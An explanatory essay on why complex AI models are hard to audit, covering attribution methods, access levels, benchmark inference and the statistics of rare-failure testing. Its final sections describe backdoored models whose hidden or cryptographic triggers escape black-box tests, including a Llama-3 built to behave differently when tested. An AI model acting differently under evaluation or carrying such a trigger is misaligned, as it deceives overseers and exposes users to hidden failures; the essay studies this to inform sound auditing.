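# Auditing opaque AI decision-making: why complex models are hard to comprehend and what evaluation before release can establish

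## What makes a model opaque, and what audits and tests do

An AI model is opaque when people cannot trace its decisions to reasons they understand. The problem arises with scoring models, which lenders, hospitals, employers and welfare agencies use to rank or sort people, and with general-purpose language models, which write text and increasingly carry out tasks on computers. An audit systematically checks a model against stated criteria. Auditors may ask whether the model treats people lawfully or does what its developer claims. With most modern models, they have to answer such questions without being able to follow the computation from beginning to end.

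### Written programs and trained models

In a conventional program, a person writes the rules. If a lender's software refuses everyone under 21, some line of code contains that rule, and a programmer can find it, read it and delete it. A trained model has no such line. Its developer chooses the general form of a calculation, which contains many adjustable numbers (the parameters, or "weights"), and a procedure for adjusting them. The model makes a prediction about an example, and the procedure measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions, the weights have whatever values produce good predictions.

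The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates this with image recognition. The first layers of a network may learn to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers may combine these into faces or objects. No programmer writes the edge detector; the network develops it during training because it helps reduce the error.

Developers of language models are in the same position. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the company's researchers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that result. In an ordinary network, each "neuron", a small unit that adds up weighted inputs and passes on a result, connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do several unrelated jobs. Each decision therefore depends on very many weights, which also contribute to very many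 other decisions.

### A score and a network that agree

A small invented example makes the difference concrete. Suppose a lender gives each applicant

- 3 points for each year since opening a first account,
- 2 points for each year in the present job,
- minus 15 for each missed payment in the last two years,
- minus 0.25 for each percentage point of the credit limit in use,
- minus 5 for each credit application in the last six months,

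and lends to anyone with 10 points or more. An applicant with eight years of credit history, four years in the job, one missed payment, 40% of the limit in use and one recent application gets 24 + 8 − 15 − 10 − 5 = 2, which means a refusal. A clerk can check the sum, and can tell the applicant that without the missed payment the total would have been 17 and the lender would have said yes. The clerk can also object to the rule itself, perhaps because it penalises people who change jobs. This is a readable model: a person can follow it in full.

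The lender could replace the score with a neural network that takes the same five inputs and passes them through two layers of 1,000 neurons each. Suppose this network, which has 1,008,001 parameters, approves and refuses exactly the same people in the lender's files. The lender can print out every parameter, and a clerk could work through one decision by hand, though at ten seconds per multiplication this would take about 350 eight-hour days. The clerk would then have the word "refuse" and pages of arithmetic in which the missed payment is mixed with the other four inputs in each of a thousand intermediate sums.

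The clerk can use the five-term score to explain the network, but only up to a point. The two agree on everyone in the files, but they may disagree on the next applicant, whose history may be unlike any before. Even where they agree, the score does not describe what the network computed. Researchers call the match between an explanation and the actual computation *faithfulness*, and an explanation can sound sensible while having little of it.

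Researchers can train networks that are easier to follow. OpenAI trained small language models with the vast majority of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few dozen connections. One task was to end a quoted string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers isolated a circuit for this that used two neurons and a handful of channels carrying information between layers. The circuit still worked when they removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when they deleted the circuit's few connections. Few explanations of neural networks are better than this. However, setting more weights to zero made a model of a given size less capable, and the models were far smaller than leading commercial ones. Large parts of their computation also remained unexplained.

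### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three reasons why people can't see how a model decides. The first is secrecy. A company or government may withhold a model's workings to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of expertise, since most people subject to a model's decisions aren't trained to read code and statistics. The third is the scale and complexity of machine learning. Optimisation over many dimensions does not follow steps that resemble human reasoning, so even a specialist with full access to the model may be unable to explain a particular decision.

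Disclosure removes secrecy. If the lender publishes its five-term score, most applicants can work out where they stand. Disclosure only partly solves a lack of expertise, because someone who can read the material still has to read it on the applicant's behalf. It does very little about complexity. Publishing the million parameters would help by letting more researchers study the network, but publication alone would not make the network less opaque, even to the people who trained it.

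These sources of opacity often occur together and are easily confused. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose regular outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. They argue that public transparency cannot support well-founded trust by itself, because many details are legitimately confidential and many need expert judgement to interpret. These are problems of secrecy and lack of expertise, and a qualified auditor bound by a nondisclosure agreement is a reasonable answer to both. This does not address complexity, because the auditor has to make sense of the same million numbers as everyone else.

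### Two meanings of "post-hoc"

The term *post-hoc*, "after the fact", has two uses in this field. In research on explanation, a post-hoc explanation is an account of a single decision, produced after the decision by a separate method or by the model itself. One common kind, feature attribution, assigns each input a share of the responsibility for the decision, such as how much of a refusal came from a missed payment and how much from debt. In discussions of auditing, a post-hoc audit is one that takes place after the system has been released, and "post-deployment audit" is the clearer name for it.

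Explaining a model's decisions and comparing its outcomes across groups are largely separate tasks. A lender can produce explanations for trial decisions a month before launch, and an auditor can compare a year of real refusals between men and women without explaining any of them. A refused applicant may have a legal right to an explanation, while a regulator who suspects discrimination needs the comparison.

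In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) draw a related distinction between explainability and auditability. A system is auditable if outsiders can examine it systematically, which depends on things like documentation, traceable data and access to logs. Explainability helps, but an unexplainable model can still be auditable if the organisation keeps good records, and even a simple score can be hard to audit without them.

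### Audits and evaluations

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define AI auditing as systematic evaluation against predetermined criteria. These criteria distinguish an audit from informal exploration. They call an audit retrospective if it examines past behaviour, and prospective if it takes place before deployment or uses cases that have not yet arisen. Brundage and colleagues divide the work into verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation measures or characterises the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it.

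The names for auditors are less settled. Cen and Alur call an auditor "external" if the organisation under audit hires it, and "third-party" only if the organisation does not. Verma and colleagues use "external" for both. The "third-party" auditors in *Frontier AI Auditing* could include firms that the developer pays. A company may therefore have paid for an audit that its website describes as an "independent third-party audit".

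Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model's capabilities and propensities before release. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it "tends to do", and notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI suggests considering both. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but is biased by gender or age. It can find the best allocation when those factors are absent but tends not to when they are present, and a test of skill alone could miss this.

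The two properties also behave differently in the mathematics. A standard model of capability gives the probability of success on a task as

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ a number for how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one,

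$$P \propto \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big),$$

so that success is likely only when the tendency $\theta$ lies in a band between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. They illustrate it with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless system goes for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the certain $10, and both lose out.

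One clear success shows that a model has a capability, but even a hundred failures may not show that it lacks one, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way. A propensity is closer to a rate, so its measured value depends on which situations the testers chose.

### Levels of access

How much an auditor can find out also depends on the access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual levels of access.

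| Access | What the auditor gets | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice, and the outputs | Test sets; searches for inputs that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible outputs | Searches guided by that information |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity, and the ability to train the model further | More powerful searches for failures; study of internal mechanisms; further training to bring out dormant abilities |
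| De facto white-box | The same operations through a controlled interface, with no copying of weights | Nearly everything that white-box access allows |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, internal test results, help from the developer's staff | Checks on data and methods; better-aimed tests |

The access in the last row is independent of the levels above it, since an auditor can have the documents without the model, or the reverse. For the lender's network, black-box access is enough to submit pairs of invented applicants who differ only in the number of missed payments. White-box access adds the million weights. But if the training data left out every customer of branches that have since closed, the quickest way to find out is probably to read the data records or ask somebody who was there. Brundage and colleagues would also give auditors governance records and interviews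 with staff, because they want audits to cover how a company makes its safety decisions as well as how its models behave.

Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. Its great advantage is that nobody can dispute where the evidence came from, because the system received a known input and gave a known output. They also list things such access cannot reveal, including the developer's intentions and whether the developer followed good practice. Casper and colleagues want considerably more access, and trials in which auditors look for a deliberately planted fault can test their case.

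### From a test score to a claim about use

Whatever access auditors have, a test scores a model on particular cases, and the people relying on the score want to know about other cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) help locate this gap by dividing the inference from test scores to other cases into steps they call generalization, extrapolation and conceptualization. They apply these steps to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The error rate of the best image-recognition systems on ImageNet fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

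Generalization needs enough samples. The score is an average over $n$ test cases,

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer to case $i$, $y_i$ is the right answer, and $\ell$ is, in the simplest version, 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. This average estimates the error rate over the whole population from which the cases came, provided that the testers drew the cases independently from that population and that the cases played no part in building the model. How many are enough is then a matter of arithmetic. Five mistakes in 100 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%, at the usual 95% confidence. Fifty in 1,000 narrow that to roughly 4% to 6.5%.

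Extrapolating from a test requires samples like those the system will meet in use. The lender knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, so a test on those files covers only approved applicants, whereas the model will have to score everyone who applies. Testing on ten times as many files would give a more precise answer about the wrong group. Even small differences between samples can matter. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet in 2019, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Well-known models did 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, though their ranking hardly changed. Recht's team attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the photographs were collected rather than to researchers tuning their models to the old test, because the drop was smaller for newer models, which had had more time for such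 tuning.

Conceptualization requires that a test measure the ability it is named for. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, although by one estimate about 20% of them have several plausible ones. To compensate, the contest counted an answer as correct if the label was anywhere among a model's five guesses. A model could therefore be marked correct for naming the right breed of dog along with four absurd guesses, while another that gave several sensible descriptions of the same scene but missed the label was marked wrong. The score therefore only partly measures skill at image classification. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better much more firmly than claims about how often a model will be wrong. That is good enough for tracking progress in a research field, but someone deciding whether to release a system also needs to know how often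 it will fail.

Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that passing each step in a separate study may still not be enough. One study may measure a language model's answers to legal questions, and another the quality of memos after a lawyer has reviewed them. Both can be sound, and both are about "legal work", but the first tests a model alone and the second tests a product together with a lawyer, so the result of one cannot simply serve as the starting point for the other. Sellers of legal-research tools skipped a step of this kind when they advertised their products as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) because the answers were grounded in retrieved documents. Researchers who measured the tools' output found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

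## Theory: what an explanation of one decision can guarantee

The lender's five-term score was an unreliable explanation of its neural network because the two might give different results for the next applicant. The best-known attribution methods describe only how the network treats one applicant. Even so, a reader cannot reliably answer some useful questions about that applicant from their output.

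### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single input. It needs only black-box access. To explain why a classifier assigned a message to some category, the software

1. represents the message as a list of words, each present or absent,
2. makes several thousand variants by deleting words at random,
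3. runs the classifier on every variant,
4. gives more weight to variants that are closer to the original,
5. fits a linear formula with a limited number of words, and reports the coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

where $f$ is the complex model, $x$ the original message, $z$ a variant and $z'$ its list of present and absent words. $D$ measures distance, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. With 5,000 variants, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

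Ribeiro and colleagues promise a good fit only near $x$, and admit that even this can fail. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches will explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to $x$, there may be no linear formula that fits it there. The user can at least measure how well the formula matches the model on the variants.

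### SHAP and its baseline

SHAP borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members, the Shapley value. Here the inputs are the team. The calculation starts from a baseline, a reference case that stands for knowing nothing about the applicant. It then switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to the applicant's, and records how much each switch changes the output. Since the order of switching can matter, the Shapley value averages over all orders:

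$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the output when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $S$ come before input $i$.

A baseline can be one invented person or a whole population, in which case $v(S)$ is an average. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, uses the average prediction given the inputs in $S$. It proves that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once. The attributions must add up to the gap between the applicant's output and the baseline output. An absent input must get an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least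 as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its attribution must not fall. The paper also shows that LIME's fitting procedure reproduces the Shapley values with a particular set of weights, but not with its usual ones.

Uniqueness is an attractive property, but none of these conditions concerns what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed.

### Two loan rules with the same explanation

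Suppose model A approves a loan only if the applicant has a steady job and no missed payments, while model B approves if either condition holds. The applicant meets both, and the baseline is someone who meets neither. With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the outputs are:

| Conditions switched to the applicant's values | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Steady job only | 0 | 1 |
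| No missed payments only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under model A, switching the job first adds 0, and switching it second adds 1. Under model B, switching it first adds 1, and switching it second adds 0. The average is 1/2 in both models, and by symmetry the payment record also gets 1/2. But if the applicant loses the job, model A refuses the loan and model B still approves it. Someone who knows only that the job "counted for half" cannot tell whether losing it would change the decision.

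LIME may do better here, depending on its settings. If it uses each of the four cases once and weights them equally, its coefficients are also 1/2 under both models. If each missing condition divides a case's weight by ten, the job's coefficient is about 0.91 under model A and 0.09 under model B, which is much closer to the effect of losing the job. But the coefficients then no longer add up to the gap from the baseline. Under model A they total 1.82, although the gap is 1.

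### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that the problem in the loan example is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is *linear* if it treats each term of a sum separately, so that when a model adds one term for each input, each input's attribution comes from its own term. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input.

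The theorem also holds only if the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave one way near the applicant and another way further away, as neural networks easily can. The baseline must include cases from that more distant region.

A single input is enough to see why the theorem holds. Take two models that score people by years in their present job, with a baseline in which all seven values are equally common:

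| Years in the job | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Model D | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 70 |

An applicant with four years in the job scores 50 under both models, and both models have an average score of 40. Any complete method must therefore report +10 for both. But one more year raises the score to 60 under model C and lowers it to 40 under model D. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, since each can have its own curve of this kind.

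Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on tests. Somebody sees the attributions and uses any rule at all to decide whether the score rises or falls near the applicant. Let sensitivity be the chance of answering "rises" when it does rise, and specificity the chance of answering "falls" when it does fall, each taken for the least favourable model in the class. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

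Tossing a coin achieves a total of 1 without looking at the attributions.

Because these are worst-case figures, SHAP may still point the right way on many actual networks, but the user would need some other reason to think that a given network is one of them. The clearest case is when the lender is known to use a linear score. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent inputs, the attribution is the input's weight times its distance from the average. The applicant is one year above the average of three, so +10 means that each year is worth ten points, as in model C.

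The theorem applies to some of the main uses of explanations, including recourse, which means advising an applicant on what they could change to get a different decision, and checking whether a model relies on an input it should ignore. A small invented model shows how badly the second use can fail. The model has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 whenever the first input is 1. If the first input is 0, it outputs 2 when the second is 1 and −2 when the second is 0. For a case with both inputs at 1, and a baseline in which all four combinations are equally common, SHAP gives 0 to the first input and 1/2 to the second. But the first input alone determines this output, and changing only the second would make no difference. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs misleading cases even for continuous models, so the problem does not depend on sudden jumps in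 the output.

A lender may approve two equally qualified people from different groups but count debt more heavily against one of them. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) similarly argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that no post-hoc method can certify the absence of such bias, because doing so from records of past decisions requires assumptions about cause and effect. An auditor who can resubmit an application with only the recorded group changed can test for some of this bias, but bias that enters through other inputs, such as a postcode, is harder to isolate.

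### Asking the model directly

An auditor can also answer the questions in the examples above by resubmitting a changed application. One extra run of the model shows whether the applicant keeps the loan after losing the job, and another shows how a fifth year of employment changes the score. If a question covers a range of changes, the auditor can sample many of them and count how often the decision flips. Bilodeau and colleagues bound the number of runs this test needs. A network as small as the lender's could complete thousands of runs in seconds.

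The auditor must specify which inputs may change, by how much, and what counts as a different result. For example, an auditor can test "Would this person have been approved with one fewer missed payment?" this way, but "Why was this person refused?" is too vague. For very small changes, the gradient, which is the model's slope at the applicant's own values, gives the direction of the effect directly. The gradient is not a complete method, so the theorem does not cover it, but it may be a poor guide to the effect of a change as large as losing a job. Applicants can rarely run the model themselves, so they depend on the lender or an auditor to ask the right question.

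### The cost of exact explanations

Computing an explanation exactly can also take a lot of computation. The Shapley formula uses every subset of the inputs. Five inputs have 32 subsets, but 64 inputs have more than $10^{19}$. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a shortcut called TreeSHAP, which uses the branching structure of decision trees to avoid going through every subset. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that, under a fairly broad assumption about the data, two common versions of SHAP can be computed in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) for linear regression and for groups of trees that predict a number. For several kinds of neural network, and for groups of trees that choose between categories, the same problem is intractable in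 general.

The difficulty of computing an explanation is a poor guide to how opaque a model is. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that computing exact SHAP values is "#P-hard" even for logistic regression with independent inputs, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle. No known algorithm does this efficiently in every case. Yet logistic regression is only a weighted sum passed through an S-shaped curve, and a person could easily read the whole model if it had five inputs.

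Other forms of explanation have similar problems. One form lists a few inputs that, when fixed, keep the decision the same with, say, 95% probability if the other inputs are chosen at random. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, prove that even deciding whether such a list of a given length exists is generally infeasible. Unless P = NP, which would make many apparently hard problems easy, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find a list anywhere near as short as the shortest one.

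*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find self-contained circuits like the one OpenAI isolated for closing quotation marks. For plain layered networks, many versions of the search are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of them unless P = NP. The search remains hard in shallow networks, and many versions are also hard to approximate.

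Some weaker goals are practical. A "quasi-minimal" circuit has at least one component it cannot work without, though it may have others it does not need. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) reports that the number of checks needed to find one grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so a network of 2,000 components needs about 11. Ensuring that no single component is superfluous can take a number of checks that grows with the square of the network's size, or about four million for the same network. Even then, the circuit may be bigger than necessary. For example, it might add a quantity and later cancel it, so that removing either step alone breaks the circuit but removing both does not.

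Hadad and colleagues also used software verification tools to prove that circuits in standard image models match the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. Circuits chosen by checking sampled inputs could stop matching after tiny changes to those inputs. The stronger guarantee is possible, at least for models of that size, but each check takes more computation.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

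A hardness proof rules out any method that is efficient on every network, but an efficient method may still exist for the networks people train. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an algorithm that computes upper and lower bounds on each SHAP value for whole batches of feature subsets at once, then splits the batches until the bounds meet. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with each image divided into 64 patches, it found the exact values in 34 seconds. It was quick because the network's output stayed constant across huge numbers of subsets.

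The algorithm did less well on other datasets. On one with 60 inputs, it bounded the values to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds but never reached exact values. On three datasets with fewer inputs, it failed to produce tight bounds, so the number of inputs alone evidently does not determine the difficulty.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that worst-case analysis is justified because nobody yet knows which special features of real networks would make the search easier. They add that existing shortcuts often give conflicting or unfaithful circuits, as one would expect if the practical problems were hard too. This is some evidence that they are hard, but a poor shortcut can also fail on an easy problem. The successes so far involve networks far smaller than a leading language model, so it seems too early to say whether the search is hard in typical cases.

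Faster computation would in any case leave the loan example untouched. Its attributions of 1/2 were already exact.

### Narrower questions

Defenders of attribution can reply that SHAP's answer of 1/2 correctly divided the credit for the gap between our applicant and somebody who met neither condition, and that the mistake was to read it as a forecast. They can cite Sarpong and Commey (2026), who argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that attributions have meaning only relative to the mathematical assumptions behind them, including the baseline and the way the method fills in missing inputs. The paper proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.

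The two loan models do get different explanations if the baseline is a neighbour who has a steady job but has missed payments. Under model A, the payment record now gets 1 and the job 0. Under model B, both get 0, because model B would have approved the neighbour anyway. These scores are a sound answer to "why this applicant and not the neighbour?" However, anyone who knows to choose that baseline could have run the model on the neighbour instead.

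Attributions seem more useful when nobody yet knows what to ask. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. Few people would have thought to test "Posting", but once LIME had listed it, a simple count showed that it appeared in 22% of the training messages and that 99% of those were in the atheism class.

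This use does not require a guarantee, because a false lead takes only a few extra checks to rule out. A list with nothing suspicious on it is much weaker evidence, because a decisive input can have a SHAP value of 0. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for features inside a network. Attributions were well above chance at locating an inserted sentiment signal but barely above chance at locating a deleted one.

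## Theory: how much testing can prove about a model

An auditor who cannot follow a model's computation can still run the model many times and count its failures. If there are none, the highest failure rate the model could still have depends partly on the number of tests and partly on how closely they resemble real use.

### Counting rare failures

Suppose a model fails on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and testers draw their inputs independently from the population the model will meet in use. The chance that all $m$ tests miss the failure is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, or roughly $e^{-m\varepsilon}$. To see at least one failure with probability $1-\eta$, the testers need about

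$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

tests. For 95% confidence, $\eta$ is 0.05 and $\ln 20$ is almost exactly 3, so a one-in-a-million failure takes about 3 million tests. An evaluation with 100,000 tests would catch it only about 9.5% of the time. If the model then handled 100 million conversations a day, about 100 of them would fail.

| Failure rate | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing one | Tests for a 99% chance | Failures per 100 million conversations |
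|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 1 |

The formula also works backwards. If $m$ tests produce no failures, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/m$.

This assumes that testers can recognise a failure. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless replies, then 3 million tests will produce about 300 false alarms along with perhaps three real failures, and somebody has to tell them apart.

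### The aircraft standard

Aircraft engineers had faced the same arithmetic problem by the early 1990s. The most often quoted requirement for civil airliners was fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not an extravagant demand. Even at that rate, just one of the many critical systems on board would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

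Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to check a similar figure by testing. A system with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in $10^{10}$ hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing and extrapolating the improvement does not help much. For one program whose failure data they used, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

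Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. Flight controls, which take ten or more inputs a second, do not qualify. Language models are probably closer to the exception, because a developer can run many copies at once and does not have to wait for users to type.

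Littlewood and Strigini looked at what a tester can conclude from a perfect record. If the tester begins with no relevant knowledge and the software runs for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and about a 9% chance of running another 10,000. Much greater confidence must rest on something other than the test, such as experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that such evidence usually adds only modestly to what testing can show. They also warn that test cases must be statistically representative of use. For example, the same operating system was much more reliable at some sites than at others.

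Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject about 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so other doubts mattered more, including whether the procedure for judging each output was trustworthy. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can validate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. In their view, the aircraft rules of 1990 had in effect demanded a very low failure probability, then accepted something weaker because nobody could demonstrate that probability.

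### When the trigger is rare in tests and common in use

Running 3 million tests on a language model is expensive but possible. Making them representative is harder. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies models whose behaviour changes on inputs that contain some trigger, when the trigger is rare in tests and common in use. One of the examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow and whose owner lives somewhere snowy. The theorem for randomly drawn tests uses these quantities:

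- $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of test inputs that may contain the trigger.
- $\delta$ is the smallest share of inputs in use that contain it.
- $m$ is the number of tests.
- $L$ is the difference in average loss between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it, where loss runs from 0 (no harm) to 1.

The tester wants to estimate the model's average loss in use. The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same replies to every input without the trigger. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than

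$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, $m = 100{,}000$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $L = 1$, and the safe model never fails. The unsafe model fails on a tenth of the inputs it receives in use, yet the tester's error may be at least $0.025 \times 0.905$, or about 0.023.

A simpler argument gives a larger figure. With probability 0.905, the tests contain no trigger and the two models produce identical results. The tester must then give the same estimate for both, although the true values are 0 and 0.1. The two errors add up to at least 0.1, so they average at least 0.05, and multiplying by 0.905 gives 0.045. Srivastava's proof includes a looser step that halves the figure.

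The result depends heavily on the trigger being 100,000 times more common in use than in tests. If the testers could sample from real traffic, they would have a 99% chance of meeting the trigger within 44 tests. A tester who thought of snow could also drive the car in snow. The theorem is therefore most worrying for triggers that nobody has thought of and for those that testing itself removes, as when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3 that researchers built to behave differently when tested. Standard black-box audits could not distinguish it from a well-behaved model, although it followed a different policy outside the evaluation. The experiment shows that this behaviour is possible with modest resources, but the researchers put it there on purpose. Srivastava likewise says that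 the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave like this.

### Testers who choose their questions

Real testers often choose each question in the light of earlier answers. For them, Srivastava proves a much weaker bound,

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon),$$

which is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ with the same numbers. The unsafe models in this proof scatter their triggers at random over all possible inputs, so every question has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of hitting one, however cleverly the tester chooses it. But random scattering also makes the triggers about as rare in use as they are in tests. A tester who ran no tests at all and reported a risk of zero would be wrong, on average, by only one in a million. That could still mean 100 failures a day for a popular chatbot. It does not mean that a clever tester would miss something that goes wrong in every tenth conversation.

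Srivastava relies on cryptography for that stronger conclusion. Some functions are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse without a secret key. The unsafe model misbehaves only when an input contains a trigger that requires the key to produce. Once the model is in use, someone with the key adds the trigger to every input, so $\delta$ is 1. A tester with realistic computing power and no key can do only negligibly better than chance at identifying the unsafe model.

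The proof assumes that such functions exist, which is a standard but unproven assumption. It also requires that the tester cannot compute the function and that someone holding the key supplies the inputs once the model is in use. These conditions describe sabotage reasonably well, but they don't fit a model that went wrong by accident, because no keyholder would be supplying its inputs.

### The white-box comparison

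Srivastava's last main theorem concerns an auditor who can look inside the model with a probe, a detector that flags inputs on which the trigger is active. The probe's quality $\gamma$ is its sensitivity (the share of triggers it flags) plus its specificity (the share of other inputs it leaves alone), minus 1. According to the theorem, the auditor can estimate the risk to within $\varepsilon_R$, with probability $1-\eta$, from

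$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from use and as many from the test population. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, $\gamma$ is 0.8. Estimating the risk to within 0.01 at 95% confidence then takes about 1.5 million samples of each kind.

Srivastava concludes that white-box probing overcomes the black-box barrier, but the comparison is uneven because only the white-box auditor receives samples from use. A black-box tester with the same samples could run the model on them and average the losses. By the inequality used in Srivastava's proof, about 18,400 runs would give the same precision.

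The published correction for the probe's mistakes also appears to be wrong. Suppose a tenth of inputs in use contain the trigger and the model fails on exactly those, so the true risk is 0.1. With the 90% probe, the formula gives about 0.012, even with unlimited samples. This can probably be fixed, since someone who knows the probe's accuracy can solve for the right answer. But measuring that accuracy requires a set of inputs already known to contain the trigger, and an auditor with such a set would already have found most of the problem.

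White-box access may well still help an auditor find a trigger, a task the theorem does not address.
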